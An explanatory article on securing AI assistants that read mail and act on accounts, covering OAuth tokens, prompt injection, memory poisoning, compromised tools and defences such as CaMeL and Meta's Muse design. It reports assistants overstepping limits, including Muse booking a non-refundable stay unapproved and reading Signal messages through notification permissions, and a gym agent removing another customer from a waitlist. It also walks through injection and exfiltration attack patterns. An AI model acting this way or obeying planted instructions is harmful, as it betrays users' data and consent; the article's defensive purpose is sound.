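# Security practices for AI assistants that hold user data and act on accounts

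## What is an AI assistant with account access, and what must its security protect?

An AI assistant with account access is a language-model-based system that reads a person's email, files and calendar and can send messages, buy things or change settings in that person's accounts. Companies offer such assistants for chores like answering mail, booking appointments and chasing refunds. The operator's security programme must protect both the private data the assistant reads and its standing power to act in the user's name.

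Many people now use these products. Meta launched its personal assistant, Muse, in September 2026, and by November people had downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d!*. Meta says about a quarter of those who set up an account return each day. Neither figure shows how many mailboxes are connected. Muse reached the United Kingdom in November, and the data protection regulator there announced that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026).

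### One request, from the user to the mailbox and back

Suppose a user types "summarise my unread mail and reply to the urgent ones". The language model cannot do this alone, because it only takes in and produces text. It relies on the harness, the surrounding software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the path of a request through OpenClaw and similar open-source assistants, which people run on machines they control. A hosted product like Muse will differ in the details but needs the same parts.

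The harness first checks that the message comes from someone authorized to give instructions. It then gathers the chat history, the user's preferences, relevant memories and a description of each available tool, and sends them to the model with the request. The model returns structured text that amounts to "call the mail tool and list unread messages". The harness parses that text and makes the call.

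The call goes through a connector, which links the assistant to an outside service such as email or a calendar. The call carries an access token, a credential that lets software act on an account without the password, within permissions called scopes. The mail service checks the token and returns the messages. The harness adds their text to everything the model has already received and runs the model again. The model might then output a summary and a call to send two replies, and that call goes through the connector in the same way. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

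Afterwards, the harness may save a note to memory, such as that the user treats mail from the landlord as urgent. In the assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, memory is a set of text files that the harness uses in later tasks.

Two features of this loop affect nearly every aspect of these systems' security. First, the model reads the user's request, the operator's instructions and a stranger's email together as one text. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four assistants they tested. Second, the model only proposes actions, and the harness can refuse them because it is what carries them out.

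### How the user grants access

For a Gmail or Microsoft mailbox, the token comes from a grant under OAuth 2.0, an internet standard. Before such schemes, an application needed a user's password to read their mail. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords this way. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A breach of any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

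With OAuth, the assistant's operator never receives the password. The harness sends the user's browser to the mail provider's sign-in page, where the user logs in and sees a consent screen listing the requested permissions. If the user agrees, the provider issues a code, and the operator's server exchanges it for two tokens.

One is the access token from the example above. Google Cloud's *Token types* lists a lifetime of one hour for user access tokens and classes them by default as bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, however they got them. The other is a refresh token, which the operator stores and uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. A Google refresh token generally lasts until the user withdraws consent or some other event revokes it, and it works only with the operator's own credentials. Microsoft's *refresh tokens* lists a default lifetime of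 90 days in most cases, and each use returns a new refresh token.

The one-hour limit protects against a stolen access token but does very little to limit the assistant, which keeps its access for as long as the refresh token is valid. Changing the password may not end that access. Microsoft keeps the refresh token valid after a password change for applications that run on a server and can store their own secret securely, which is how a hosted assistant would normally connect. In that case, the user has to revoke the grant to end the assistant's access.

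The scopes decide what the tokens are good for. Google offers these for Gmail, among others:

| Scope | What it permits | Google's class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Send email on the user's behalf | Sensitive |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently | Restricted |
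| Full mailbox | Read, compose, send and permanently delete all email | Restricted |

"Restricted" scopes give the widest access to user data and subject the application to stricter checks. The example request needs the first two scopes together, or gmail.modify. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will do, but every scope on its list that covers drafts also covers sending, and none restricts whom the assistant may write to. A user who wants "drafts only" or "reply only to people I know" must rely on the assistant's own software to enforce that limit. Meta offers finer settings for Muse, which can limit access to a single task, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

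OAuth also works only with services that offer it. Where a retailer has no connector, Muse works through the retailer's website, as The Paypers reported, and may have to log in. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes secure storage that lets Muse use the passwords people type without seeing them. This keeps passwords away from the model but, unlike OAuth, doesn't limit what they give access to or how long they work.

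### What there is to protect

The obvious asset to protect is the data, which includes the messages and files the assistant can fetch and the copies it accumulates in memory, chat history and logs. Pirch and colleagues point out that even the intermediate messages between model and tools can hold sensitive material that the user never sees on screen.

Security must also protect the assistant's tokens. An intruder who steals a refresh token and the operator's credentials can get into the mailbox without deceiving the model. From there, the intruder may be able to take over the user's other accounts, because other services send their password-reset messages to the mailbox. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) gives the example of an attacker asking an email assistant to forward those messages.

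An assistant's power to act needs its own protection, since an assistant can do harm without leaking anything. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, one Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. There was no sign of an attacker. The harness let the booking through without the user's approval.

Security must also protect the data of everyone who writes to the user, none of whom were asked for consent. Another Meta employee told colleagues that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had not connected. Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac it used accessibility and screenshot tools. An iPhone blocked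 the same requests. Signal's encryption still protected the messages in transit, but Muse used permissions granted for one purpose for another. Apple has since restricted this route on the Mac.

Security must also protect other customers of the same assistant. Employees reported that Muse had sent them bank balances and childcare messages that were not theirs, and some feared that it was mixing up accounts. Meta attributed many of these cases to hallucination, where a model makes things up. Reuters could not establish whether the data belonged to real people. This uncertainty is itself a security problem, because the output alone does not show whether a bank balance was leaked or invented.

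### Three kinds of attack

Prompt injection is text placed in content the assistant reads, such as an email or web page, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard example, in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that lead the assistant to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The assistant uses a valid token, so the attacker does not need to break into the mail service. The attack works because models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from other text they read.

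Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack that mixes untrusted text into database commands. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. The Forum's definition is wider because it includes hostile text typed by the user, which it calls "direct" injection. For an email assistant, the main concern is indirect injection, in which the hostile text comes from someone else and the user is the victim.

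Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an assistant's stored memory so that it affects later tasks. For example, an email says that the user's accountant has a new address, and the harness saves this as a fact. Two months later the user asks the assistant to send the accountant some tax papers, and the assistant sends them to the attacker. By then the user may have deleted the original email, and nothing in the later request looks suspicious. Pirch and colleagues single out the moment when the harness condenses a long conversation to save space, because injected text can then pass into lasting memory.

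A compromised tool is a program the assistant relies on that has come under an attacker's control. For example, a user might add a third-party mail sorter whose latest version secretly copies messages to an outside server. Such a tool can steal data directly, and it can also deliver a prompt injection because its output is added to the text the model reads. Pirch and colleagues cite the security service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw in February 2026.

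### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let prompt injection turn into data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the assistant fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Willison lists 17 products and services in which researchers had reported this kind of attack by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data was sent out, but the models could still follow planted instructions.

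An email assistant normally has all three properties as soon as the user connects it. The inbox contains private data, and also untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can put text into it. The assistant can send data out by email. Removing its permission to send email does not fully prevent leaks, because a tool that requests a web page, loads an image or offers the user a link to click can also send data out.

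The Frontier Model Forum suggests removing or narrowing one of the three. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, open only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients. Each restriction would make the example request safer but would also make the assistant less useful for it. For example, an assistant that reads only trusted senders would miss urgent mail that sometimes comes from strangers.

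The test covers only theft. If the assistant is able to delete mail or buy things, an attacker who wants it to do so needs only a way to plant text that it will read.

### Who is responsible for what

The Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, divides security work among five parties in its June 2026 brief. The model developer anticipates how others will deploy the model and keeps working on its resistance to injection and memory poisoning. The deployer, who puts the assistant in front of users, applies established controls: isolated environments, minimal access, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. Providers of tools and harnesses supply components to the developer and deployer. The brief describes their role but gives them no specific duties, which is strange because it discusses compromised tools at length. Third-party services, such as the mail provider or a shop, may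 be able to detect how much authority an assistant has. Users choose what to connect and what to allow. One company can fill several of these roles, as Meta does with Muse, which runs on Meta's own model.

The user's share of responsibility is the most contentious. The Forum notes that potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, and Meta's terms hold users responsible for what Muse does. But the Forum also wants guidance to match the layers each party directly controls, and the Signal case shows how little of this a user controls. Google told Reuters that people must deliberately grant access to Android notifications. But the employee did not recall being asked about other apps, and a colleague found that Muse had the notification permission by default. Even a user who had tapped "allow" could hardly have thought they were agreeing to let Muse read encrypted messages.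 It seems fair to hold users responsible for what a consent screen made plain, and the deployer responsible for the rest.

Most of the security programme therefore falls to the deployer. The first part is limiting the damage an attack can do, because an injected email that achieves little when the assistant has narrow permissions can empty a mailbox when it has broad ones. The deployer also finds flaws before attackers do, patches them, detects intrusions, responds when an assistant or its tokens are compromised, and reports the incident to those who need to know. Finally, reviewers from outside the deployer's organisation check that these measures exist and work.

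## How does securing one differ from securing ordinary software?

Ordinary software follows steps that its developers wrote in advance, so a reviewer can read the code that sends payment reminders and work out when it will send one. An AI assistant's harness is ordinary software too, but its next step depends on the model's output, which depends in turn on whatever text the model has just read. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US government that organisations adopting such systems must trust the systems' judgment as well as their execution. Many familiar security measures still work on an assistant, but some of their assumptions do not hold.

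### Instructions and data arrive as one text

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on programs that send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname, and its developer builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database will run it as part of the command. An attacker may be able to copy or alter the entire database this way.

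Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. When a visitor searches for a surname, the program sends the database a command with a marked gap where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the gap, so it can only compare the visitor's text with the surnames on file. This holds for every input, including tricks that no attacker has thought of yet.

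David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. In his example, a recruitment tool asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements, but the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. A database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's question and the hidden line.

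Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to favour its operator's instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. These measures make the hidden line less likely to work, but none guarantees that the model will ignore it. Based on how current models work, David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

He advises designers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and to plan for prompt injections that succeed. In the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the assistant's tools would allow. If the operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also warns that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases, and are now rare because a decade of breaches led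 to safer defaults.

Developers of assistants do not promise to eliminate prompt injection either. The Frontier Model Forum describes research on the problem as "still maturing" and advises against relying on detection alone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, calls instructions to the model a weak defence and recommends limits that still work when the model is mistaken or manipulated.

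Other companies took a similar position when NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on the subject. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed the replies. Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike were among those that wanted at least one deterministic control outside the model, meaning a fixed rule that gives the same answer every time. Two think tanks cited adaptive attacks (ones that adjust to the defence they face) that got past published defences more than 90% of the time.

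Software around the model can restore some of the missing separation between instructions and data. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in an email cannot silently change the command. This is closer to a parameterised query than any amount of training is, but the protection comes from the software that runs the code, and the model itself is as easy to confuse as before.

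### An attack that usually fails can still succeed

An ordinary software flaw is usually repeatable. The same input triggers the same fault, so a developer can reproduce it, correct the code and add a test that will catch the fault if it returns. (Some bugs depend on timing and are harder to reproduce, and developers dislike them for that reason.)

A model's failures are probabilistic. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), explains that seemingly identical prompts can lead to different actions. This happens because models generate text partly at random and the surrounding context varies. Blocking an attack once is therefore little evidence that the next attempt will be blocked.

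Suppose that a planted email has a 1% chance of hijacking an assistant, and that an attacker sends 100 of them. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, all 100 fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same formula gives the other values here:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
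| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a defense cuts an attack's success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps when attempts are expensive or easy to notice, but it helps less when the attacker can send them by email for almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, and the true chance can be higher or lower if they aren't. Suppose one in a hundred wordings always works and the rest never do, so the average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success. Picking a new wording at random each time brings the chance back to 63%. The chance is higher than calculated if the attacker can see what failed and revise the next email, and lower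 if a defender notices the early failures and blocks the sender. David C expects most attackers to need some practice, so he recommends watching for failed tool calls.

Whether attacks succeed independently matters less when an attacker targets many people at once. If someone sends one email to each of a million mailboxes, and each email has a 1% chance of working, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 10,000 whether or not the outcomes are independent. But a wording that fools one copy of a model may fool most of the others, so the campaign could hijack almost none of the assistants or nearly all of them.

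A single passed test does not show that an assistant is safe. Testers have to repeat each attack many times and report how often it succeeds. The operator then has to decide what success rate it can accept, given how often attackers can try.

### A valid token does not show that anyone authorised the action

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a company whose subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse while it is processing approved invoices. An employee who notices this recognises the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone with the authority to decide. Conventional software stops because the renewal falls outside its rules. Because invoice processing needs the signing service, an AI assistant may treat the renewal as part of the job and try to pay.

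The payment might pass every technical check, since the assistant's credential is valid, the vendor may be on the approved list and the amount may be within the limit. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract that nobody at the company has agreed to.

The conventional program, given the same payment permission, would never have used it for a renewal, because nobody had written code to do so. Its code limited what it could do in addition to its permissions, which let organisations grant software broader permissions than it needed without causing problems. An assistant removes that second limit because the model can propose any action its tools allow, so it may use permissions that have sat unused for years.

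In August 2026, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The assistant did what its user had asked, but took steps the user had not explicitly approved.

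An attacker can exploit the same gap. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its own privileges on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical assistant that installs security patches on company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The assistant deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the person asking had no right to delete them. In another of their scenarios, an attacker uses a purchasing assistant's excessive privileges to approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out every action.

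The service that carries out an important action therefore has to check more than whether the token is valid. OpenAI wants it to establish who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits, and wants separate approval for anything outside the task. This is harder than checking a token because somebody has to define the task precisely enough for software to enforce it. A request like "sort out my travel" is harder to define that precisely than "process this month's approved invoices."

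Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that US federal rules and guidance for handling incidents do not fit cases where an authorised assistant causes the harm.

### Tools that are safe alone can be dangerous together

In ordinary software, developers decide which functions run and in what order, and a reviewer can follow the sequence in the code. In an assistant, the model picks the sequence while the task is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the model may chain tools in ways nobody anticipated, which can turn a small error into a serious one.

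Willison's lethal trifecta is the best-known harmful combination, but there are others. OpenAI points out that a shell, a tool that runs commands directly on a computer, can bypass higher-level controls when the assistant also has unrestricted network access. For example, an operator might restrict which addresses the email tool can write to, but the assistant could still use the shell to send a file to any server on the internet.

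Reviewing each tool separately will miss these combinations. An assistant with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and 8,000 possible sequences of three calls if a tool can repeat, which is too many to examine by hand. A more practical approach is to sort tools by what they can do (read private data, take in outside text, send something out, change something) and test combinations of those properties. OpenAI recommends treating such tests as security tests in their own right.

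Updates to tools add to the problem, because a connector that can only read today may gain the power to write when its supplier updates it. In ordinary software, a new function in a library does nothing until a developer writes code that calls it. But an assistant's harness may add the new function to the model's list of tools, and the model could then call it the same day. OpenAI therefore advises companies to block new functions until the person responsible has reviewed them.

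### A new model can change behaviour under unchanged code

An operator can replace the model without changing the harness, the connectors or the permissions, and the assistant may then handle the same email differently. It might resist an injection that worked before, follow one that previously failed, or start calling a tool it had rarely used.

Replacing an assistant's model is similar to updating a library in ordinary software. But when a library changes, the developer can usually compare the old and new code, see what changed and test those parts. Comparing the numbers that make up two models does not reveal which instructions in emails the new one will follow, so the operator has to run it to find out.

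The results of earlier security tests may not hold for a new model, even if it is generally more capable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing under changes in tools, models and access, and keeping earlier versions so that the operator can return to one it knows behaves well. An operator that rents its model from another company also needs notice of changes and a way to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

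The agencies add that models may behave differently while someone is evaluating them. A good laboratory result may therefore overstate how safely the assistant will act in a real mailbox. Memory also makes tests less representative of real use. Two customers can run the same model and code but have months of different stored notes, and testers who use a fresh account will not see how the assistant behaves with either set.

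### What has not changed

An assistant still runs on servers, stores data in databases and communicates over networks, all of which attackers can target in the usual ways. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against such systems, cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 software frameworks that connect models to tools. Each flaw could let an attacker run their own code. Developers can fix such flaws permanently through careful programming.

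Established defences still work, particularly those outside the model. A network rule that blocks unknown servers works whether the request comes from a hijacked model, a careless user or a conventional virus. Identity management determines which people and programs can connect, and lets the operator cut any of them off. Isolation stops a fault in one customer's session from reaching another's. Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, though an assistant's logs also need to show what the model read and which tools it called.

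Attackers also still use their old methods. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) reports that they overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise, which means tampering with software the target relies on. These methods are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks optimised against a particular model. It would be a mistake for an operator to spend its whole security budget on preventing prompt injection while an employee's stolen password could open its store of refresh tokens.

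This finding deserves some caution. It rests on studies from 2023 and 2024, before millions of people had connected an assistant to their accounts. It also compares the old methods with technically demanding attacks on models, but many prompt injections require little technical skill. Writing a persuasive sentence in an email takes about as much skill as phishing does. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that there are relatively few documented incidents to learn from, and they still recommend preparing for attacks on models because of the harm these could do.

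### The official positions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners tell organisations to manage these systems within their established security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the comments it had received. Respondents widely agreed that AI agents bring new threats, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that the fundamentals of cyber security remain relevant but need adapting.

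That agreement is useful evidence of what practitioners think, but many respondents have a commercial interest in the answer. A company spends less extending a framework it already follows than complying with a new one. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several firms asking for special digital identities for AI agents are promoting their own designs as the foundation.

The Five Eyes agencies go further than the companies and advise organisations to use these systems only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise being able to contain and reverse damage over efficiency gains. They wrote this for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, not for people choosing a personal assistant. But a private mailbox can hold medical letters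 and bank statements, so it is hardly less sensitive than many office systems. Connecting an assistant to all of it goes against the agencies' advice.

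## Which controls limit the damage a hijacked assistant can do?

Designers of AI assistants have to assume that some prompt injections will work. The harm they do depends on controls outside the model, which determine what the assistant can read, where it can send information and which actions need someone else's approval. An instruction telling the assistant never to forward bank statements is not such a control. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies such instructions, so text it reads later can override them.

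### Measuring the possible damage

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing designs. The reachable surface is the data and systems the assistant can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send data to. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the assistant can complete before it needs another independent decision, such as a person's approval. These measures are qualitative, but they make it easier to see the effect of changing the assistant's permissions.

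Consider a hypothetical email assistant that has no tools apart from the mailbox. The user reads its answers as plain text, with no images or clickable links that could carry data out. The operator could give it any of three levels of access:

| Measure | Read only | Read and draft | Read and send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable surface | Every message in the mailbox | Every message, plus the drafts folder | Every message, plus any email address in the world |
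| Maximum completed effect | The user receives a false summary | A harmful draft waits in the drafts folder | Private mail reaches an attacker |
| Effective blast radius | Whatever the user does because of the false summary | The same, plus anything the user sends without checking | The whole mailbox, and other accounts that send password resets to it |

A hijacked assistant with read-only access can open every message but cannot send them anywhere. It can still mislead the user, for example by falsely reporting that the landlord has new bank details. If the assistant can also write drafts, the attacker can prepare an email to an outside address with private documents attached, but the user has to press "send". If the assistant can send email itself, the attacker doesn't need the user to approve it, and nobody can recall a stolen message once it is sent.

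The middle column depends on which controls still work. Gmail has no drafts-only scope, so only the operator's software prevents the drafting assistant from sending email. That limit holds when an injected email fools the model, but an intruder who steals the token can bypass it and send whatever they like. They can then do as much damage with the drafting assistant's token as with the sending assistant's.

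OpenAI also warns that requiring approval before sending does not undo a read of sensitive data or close other ways for data to leave. If the operator gives the read-only assistant a web search tool, a hijacked model can put private text into its search queries. The worst possible outcome is then data theft, even though the mailbox permissions have not changed.

Limiting what the assistant can read reduces the damage even when it cannot send anything. If a mailbox holds 20,000 messages and 200 of them arrived this week, an assistant restricted to this week's mail exposes only 1% of them. The restriction also prevents the assistant from finding older messages the user may want, such as a boiler warranty from three years ago.

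### Limiting what the credentials allow

Narrow scopes limit what a hijacked assistant can reach, but a scope usually lasts as long as the connection, even though the assistant may need it for only a minute. OpenAI describes a finer arrangement for companies, in which the company's system creates a token when an employee gives the assistant a task. The token is tied to that employee, that running copy of the assistant and the task's purpose. The harness then exchanges it for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one action. When asked to summarise mail, the assistant holds a credential only for reading, so an injected instruction to forward a message fails because no credential for sending exists yet.

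To limit an assistant's permissions to what each task needs, someone has to work out those needs in advance. A request such as "Summarise my mail and reply to the urgent ones" needs a second permission halfway through, to send the replies, and the system must either grant it automatically or interrupt the user. If the mail service doesn't offer permissions this narrow, the operator must enforce the limits at its own gateway in front of the service.

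Short-lived tokens do little against hijacking, because the harness keeps renewing them. They do more to limit the damage from theft, but a thief who copies a one-hour token could still download all 20,000 messages in 33 minutes at ten a second. Short lifetimes cause little disruption while the operator can renew tokens automatically. If the user has to be present for each renewal, overnight tasks will stop.

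A credential broker holds the credentials so that the assistant never has them. When the model proposes listing unread mail, the harness sends the request to the broker without a token. The broker checks the request against the assistant's permissions, attaches the real token, calls the mail service and returns only the messages. An attacker who uses an injected email to ask the assistant for its password gets nothing, because neither the model nor the harness has it. But the attacker can still get the assistant to ask the broker to forward a message, and the broker will do so if the permissions allow it. The broker also holds many credentials, which makes it a better target than any single assistant.

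A broker does not protect secrets that arrive as ordinary data, such as the one-time passcodes that many services email to their customers. An attacker who can read a passcode may be able to log in. Meta filters these codes out of the email that Muse handles. Specially formatted text got past the filter, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, and Meta says it has fixed this. Filtering out the codes also prevents the assistant from finishing logins that need them.

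### Limiting where the assistant runs and what it can reach

Isolation confines the software that an assistant runs, so that a flaw in one part does not expose everything else on the computer. The two common methods are containers and virtual machines. A container gives a program its own view of files and the network, but the program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. Software called a hypervisor divides one physical server among many virtual machines.

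An attacker can escape from a container through a flaw in the shared kernel. Escaping from a virtual machine usually requires a flaw in the hypervisor or the software around it, which gives the attacker much less code to target. Virtual machines use more memory and processing power than containers. Both prevent the assistant from accessing files on the user's laptop unless the user shares them.

OpenAI notes that a harness does not provide isolation by itself, although people may assume it does. In all four open-source assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that decides which files the assistant may open runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. Operating systems avoid this arrangement because it lets an attacker who takes over the code that handles hostile input also tamper with the access check.

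Egress control restricts where the assistant can send data. The simplest form is a list of approved destinations, which works for a bookkeeping assistant that deals with one bank and one mail provider, but not for an assistant shopping for a washing machine, because nobody can list every useful shop in advance. A gateway can instead assess each request and ask the user about suspicious ones, but it will sometimes misjudge a request.

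Neither form restricts what the assistant does within an approved service. If the rules allow the assistant to contact Gmail, it can use Gmail to write to anyone, because a network rule checks only which service it connects to. Limits on recipients have to go into the mail tool or the broker, which can check what the request would do.

A logged-out mode lets the assistant browse the web without the user's saved logins. A hostile page may still hijack the model, but the model will have no logged-in accounts to act on. This mode is enough for comparing hotels but not for changing a booking. It protects the user less if the harness loads their memories and chat history into the same session, since a hostile page can try to extract that data.

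### Asking the user

Asking the user to confirm actions is the most familiar way to limit the damage a hijacked assistant can do, but it only works if the user considers each request before approving it. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 3,000 is malicious. The user will see a malicious request about once every 100 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones, and by then will probably have stopped reading carefully, a problem called approval fatigue. If the user reads one prompt in ten, confirmation will stop at most about one attack in ten.

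A Muse flaw from September 2026 put users' private emails and files at risk. To exploit it, an attacker had to get the user to ask Muse to summarise a malicious page, and the user then had to press "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* reported the flaw, citing The Information's account of an internal incident report. Meta responded by making its warnings clearer and more prominent.

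It seems better to ask users for confirmation rarely, and only before actions that are hard to reverse. A more prominent warning may help someone who has never seen one, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts. Each prompt should show the actual recipient, amount or attachment, which the harness can take from the tool call. If the harness instead shows the model's description of the action, a successful injection may have written that description.

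### Splitting the task

An operator can also ensure that no single session has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). For the request to summarise mail and answer the urgent messages, the operator could use two sessions. One reads the inbox and writes the summary but cannot send anything. The other can send but reads only what the user types, so the user has to tell it what to say in every reply.

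Keeping the session that reads messages separate from the session that sends them is safe but tedious. Letting the reading session pass suggested replies to the sending session is more convenient, but the replies can include an attacker's text. To do this safely, the software has to track where each piece of data came from.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL is a design that does this. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user types "send Priya the report she asked for in her last email":

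1. A planning model sees the request and the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language, with steps to fetch Priya's last email, extract the name of the report, find that file and send it to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable. The planning model never reads it.
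3. A separate "quarantined" model reads the email to find the report's name. It has no tools, and can only fill in the value that the program asked for.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. Values inherit the labels of whatever they derive from, so the report's name carries a label showing that it came from an email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy written in ordinary code. A policy might allow a file to leave only if the recipient already has access to it, or if the user named the file. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

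Suppose an attacker forged the email from Priya and hid instructions in it to send the user's tax returns to an outside address. The hidden text can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter opened the email. It might cause the quarantined model to return "tax return 2025" as the name of the report. But the interpreter tracks where the name came from and who has access to the file, so it blocks the call because the name came from an email and Priya has no access. If the policy had a gap, the program would send the file to the address it had for the real Priya.

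This protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. The design handles requests such as "do whatever my manager asks in her last message" poorly, because nobody can write the plan without reading the untrusted text. Someone also has to write policies for every tool. If these are too strict, the user has to confirm so many actions that approval fatigue returns.

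CaMeL also doesn't stop a hostile email from making the quarantined model write a false summary, because writing a summary involves no forbidden tool call. This is the problem in the first column of the earlier table.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a related design called FIDES. It also labels data and enforces policy in ordinary code, but its planning model may read untrusted text when a task requires it. The software then treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocks actions that the policy reserves for trusted input. This allows more flexible plans, but reading one stranger's email can rule out consequential actions for the rest of the task.

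Both designs control only the actions that pass through their own software. If a web page exploits a flaw in the browser that opens it, the attacker's code can run without making a tool call that the interpreter could check. Researchers got into Meta's Muse this way.

### How Meta built Muse

Meta published Muse's security design on 8 September 2026, the day the product launched. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the company designed the system "to assume the agent may be under attack". Staff had been using Muse with their own inboxes since early 2026, which Sheasha admits "didn't always work out as planned".

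Each user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. It stores the user's data and the credentials for connected services, and the phone and web apps connect to it directly. Meta says only limited data leaves the machine, for running the language model and for telemetry (reports on how the system is working).

Meta divides that machine into two zones. The harness, the user's working files and every tool that Muse runs are in a container called the runtime cell. A program with root access (full administrative control) inside the cell has only the rights of an unprivileged account outside it. The cell has its own file system and virtual network connection, and Meta has blocked some of the requests that programs can normally make to the kernel.

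The security services run outside the cell. One uses separate models and classifiers to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. A credential service keeps the real credentials from the harness. Sentinel, the egress gateway, checks outbound traffic and can require the user's approval. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's promise that "nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it".

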